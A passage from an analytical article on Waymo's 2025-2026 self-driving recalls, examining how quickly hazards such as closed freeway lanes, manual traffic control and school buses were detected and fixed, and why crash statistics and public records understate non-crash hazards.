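A second recall filed on 19 November concerned people directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Police officers at junctions and obstructed views are each foreseeable, but here they occurred together while the car still needed the officer's instructions. A plausibility check that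 keeps track of people who disappear behind an obstacle could help, provided the planner also retains the person's last instruction. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

### Who noticed, and how quickly Waymo acted

The next table compares the first known event in each of four cases with the first reported change to the software or to where the cars could drive.

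| Problem | First known event | First reported change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 20 April | Same day |
| Bay Area closures | 18 May 2026 | 19 May | 1 day |
| Autumn closures | 1 October 2026 or later | 6 November | Up to 36 days |
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 5 November | 44 days |

Waymo acted fastest after a flooded road and after seven entries on one day, which were hard to overlook. It took longer when events were scattered over several weeks. Some delay is unavoidable because engineers have to gather similar events and distinguish a rise from chance. Restricting where the cars drive is also quicker than changing the software. While engineers worked on the fix, Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses, for instance by avoiding streets near schools when buses were running, though this would have limited its service somewhat.

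These delays start from the first event that Waymo knows of, so they leave out any time during which the weakness existed unnoticed. For the school buses, that time may have been short, since Waymo traced the behaviour to a release widely deployed only about a week before the first known event. The freeway weakness may be much older. The June recall covers systems going back to March 2022, although the earliest entry that Waymo describes is from April 2026. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), a Waymo spokesperson says that the cars had driven on California freeways for years before public rides began there in November 2025. The weakness may have gone unnoticed during that time because the cars met too few of the closures that trigger it, or a later software change may have introduced it.

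It is also unclear who noticed the freeway problem first. In June, Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had identified "an area of improvement" and voluntarily restricted its freeway driving. But Wilkins describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a San Francisco construction zone in May with police in pursuit. The passengers and the police must have known at once that something was wrong. The committee met the day after the May entries, so the information reached the right people quickly, but it could have come from a runtime monitor, a passenger or the police.

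The cars' software apparently did not classify these situations as emergencies. Waymo describes the cars as driving "at speed" in construction zones, as they would if the software had detected no obstruction. The recording triggers based on hard braking or minimal risk manoeuvres would have missed the cars entering these zones, but complaints and a comparison of the car's position with known closures could have caught it.

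### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving. That is a reasonable description of recalls in general. A company that looks hard for weaknesses and reports them will file more recalls than one that does not. The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of safety, and whether a problem recurs after a remedy is more informative.

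The company also points to its crash record. Rivers reports Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the school bus recall. These are the company's own comparisons. Even if they are accurate, overall figures like these could barely change when a new danger to road crews appears. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis cause five. If closed lanes added one more robotaxi crash, the reduction would still be 94%, despite the new danger to crews working there.

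Distance driven has a similar limitation. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, but it had already passed 100 million by July 2025, four months before it offered public freeway rides, so a large part of the total provides little evidence about freeway closures. A more useful rate would divide the entries by the number of closures the cars encountered. Twenty-four entries would mean one failure in 1,000 if the cars had encountered 24,000 closures, but one in ten if they had encountered 240.

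Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries. If the entries were independent, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. Three of them happened at the same closure, so the evidence is weaker than this figure implies. The school bus behaviour caused no collisions either, so neither problem would appear in crash statistics, though leading indicators could reveal them.

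### Hazards that never become public

US rules make crashes much more visible than hazardous driving that causes no crash. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Companies with automated vehicles reported 927 crashes in 12 months, according to the California State Assembly. A car that enters an empty closed lane without hitting anything need not appear in that count.

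Since 1 July 2026, California police can issue notices of noncompliance to the operators of driverless cars that break traffic laws, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* explains. These notices can record a violation that doesn't cause a crash, but only if an officer sees it or learns of it. Violations on busy streets are therefore more likely to be recorded than those on an empty freeway at night.

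A hazard that a developer finds in its own data and fixes in the next release may leave no public trace. The school bus event of 22 September 2025 led to no citation, and it is public only because Waymo later had to explain a series of similar events. Publication can also come long after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes a 2025 recall of Waymo cars that might hit gates and chains, but the recall concerns software older than a November 2024 release.

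Looking only at public incidents can make internal monitoring seem much worse than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 hazards in a year and its own staff fix 90 of them without publicity. The other ten become public, eight of them first noticed by outsiders. Someone who saw only those ten would conclude that outsiders find 80% of hazards, when the true figure is 8%. The same public record could come from a developer that had only those ten hazards and found two of them itself. Neither the public record nor the developer's files include hazards that nobody has noticed, so even complete access would not show how many remain.

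A reviewer can still reduce the bias by asking the developer for a list of every hazard it has confirmed, including those it fixed without a recall. For each hazard, the list should give the earliest occurrence in the logs, the date someone recognised it, and whether that person was an employee, a passenger or a police officer. Searching old recordings again after each discovery matters most, because they may contain events earlier than the first known one.
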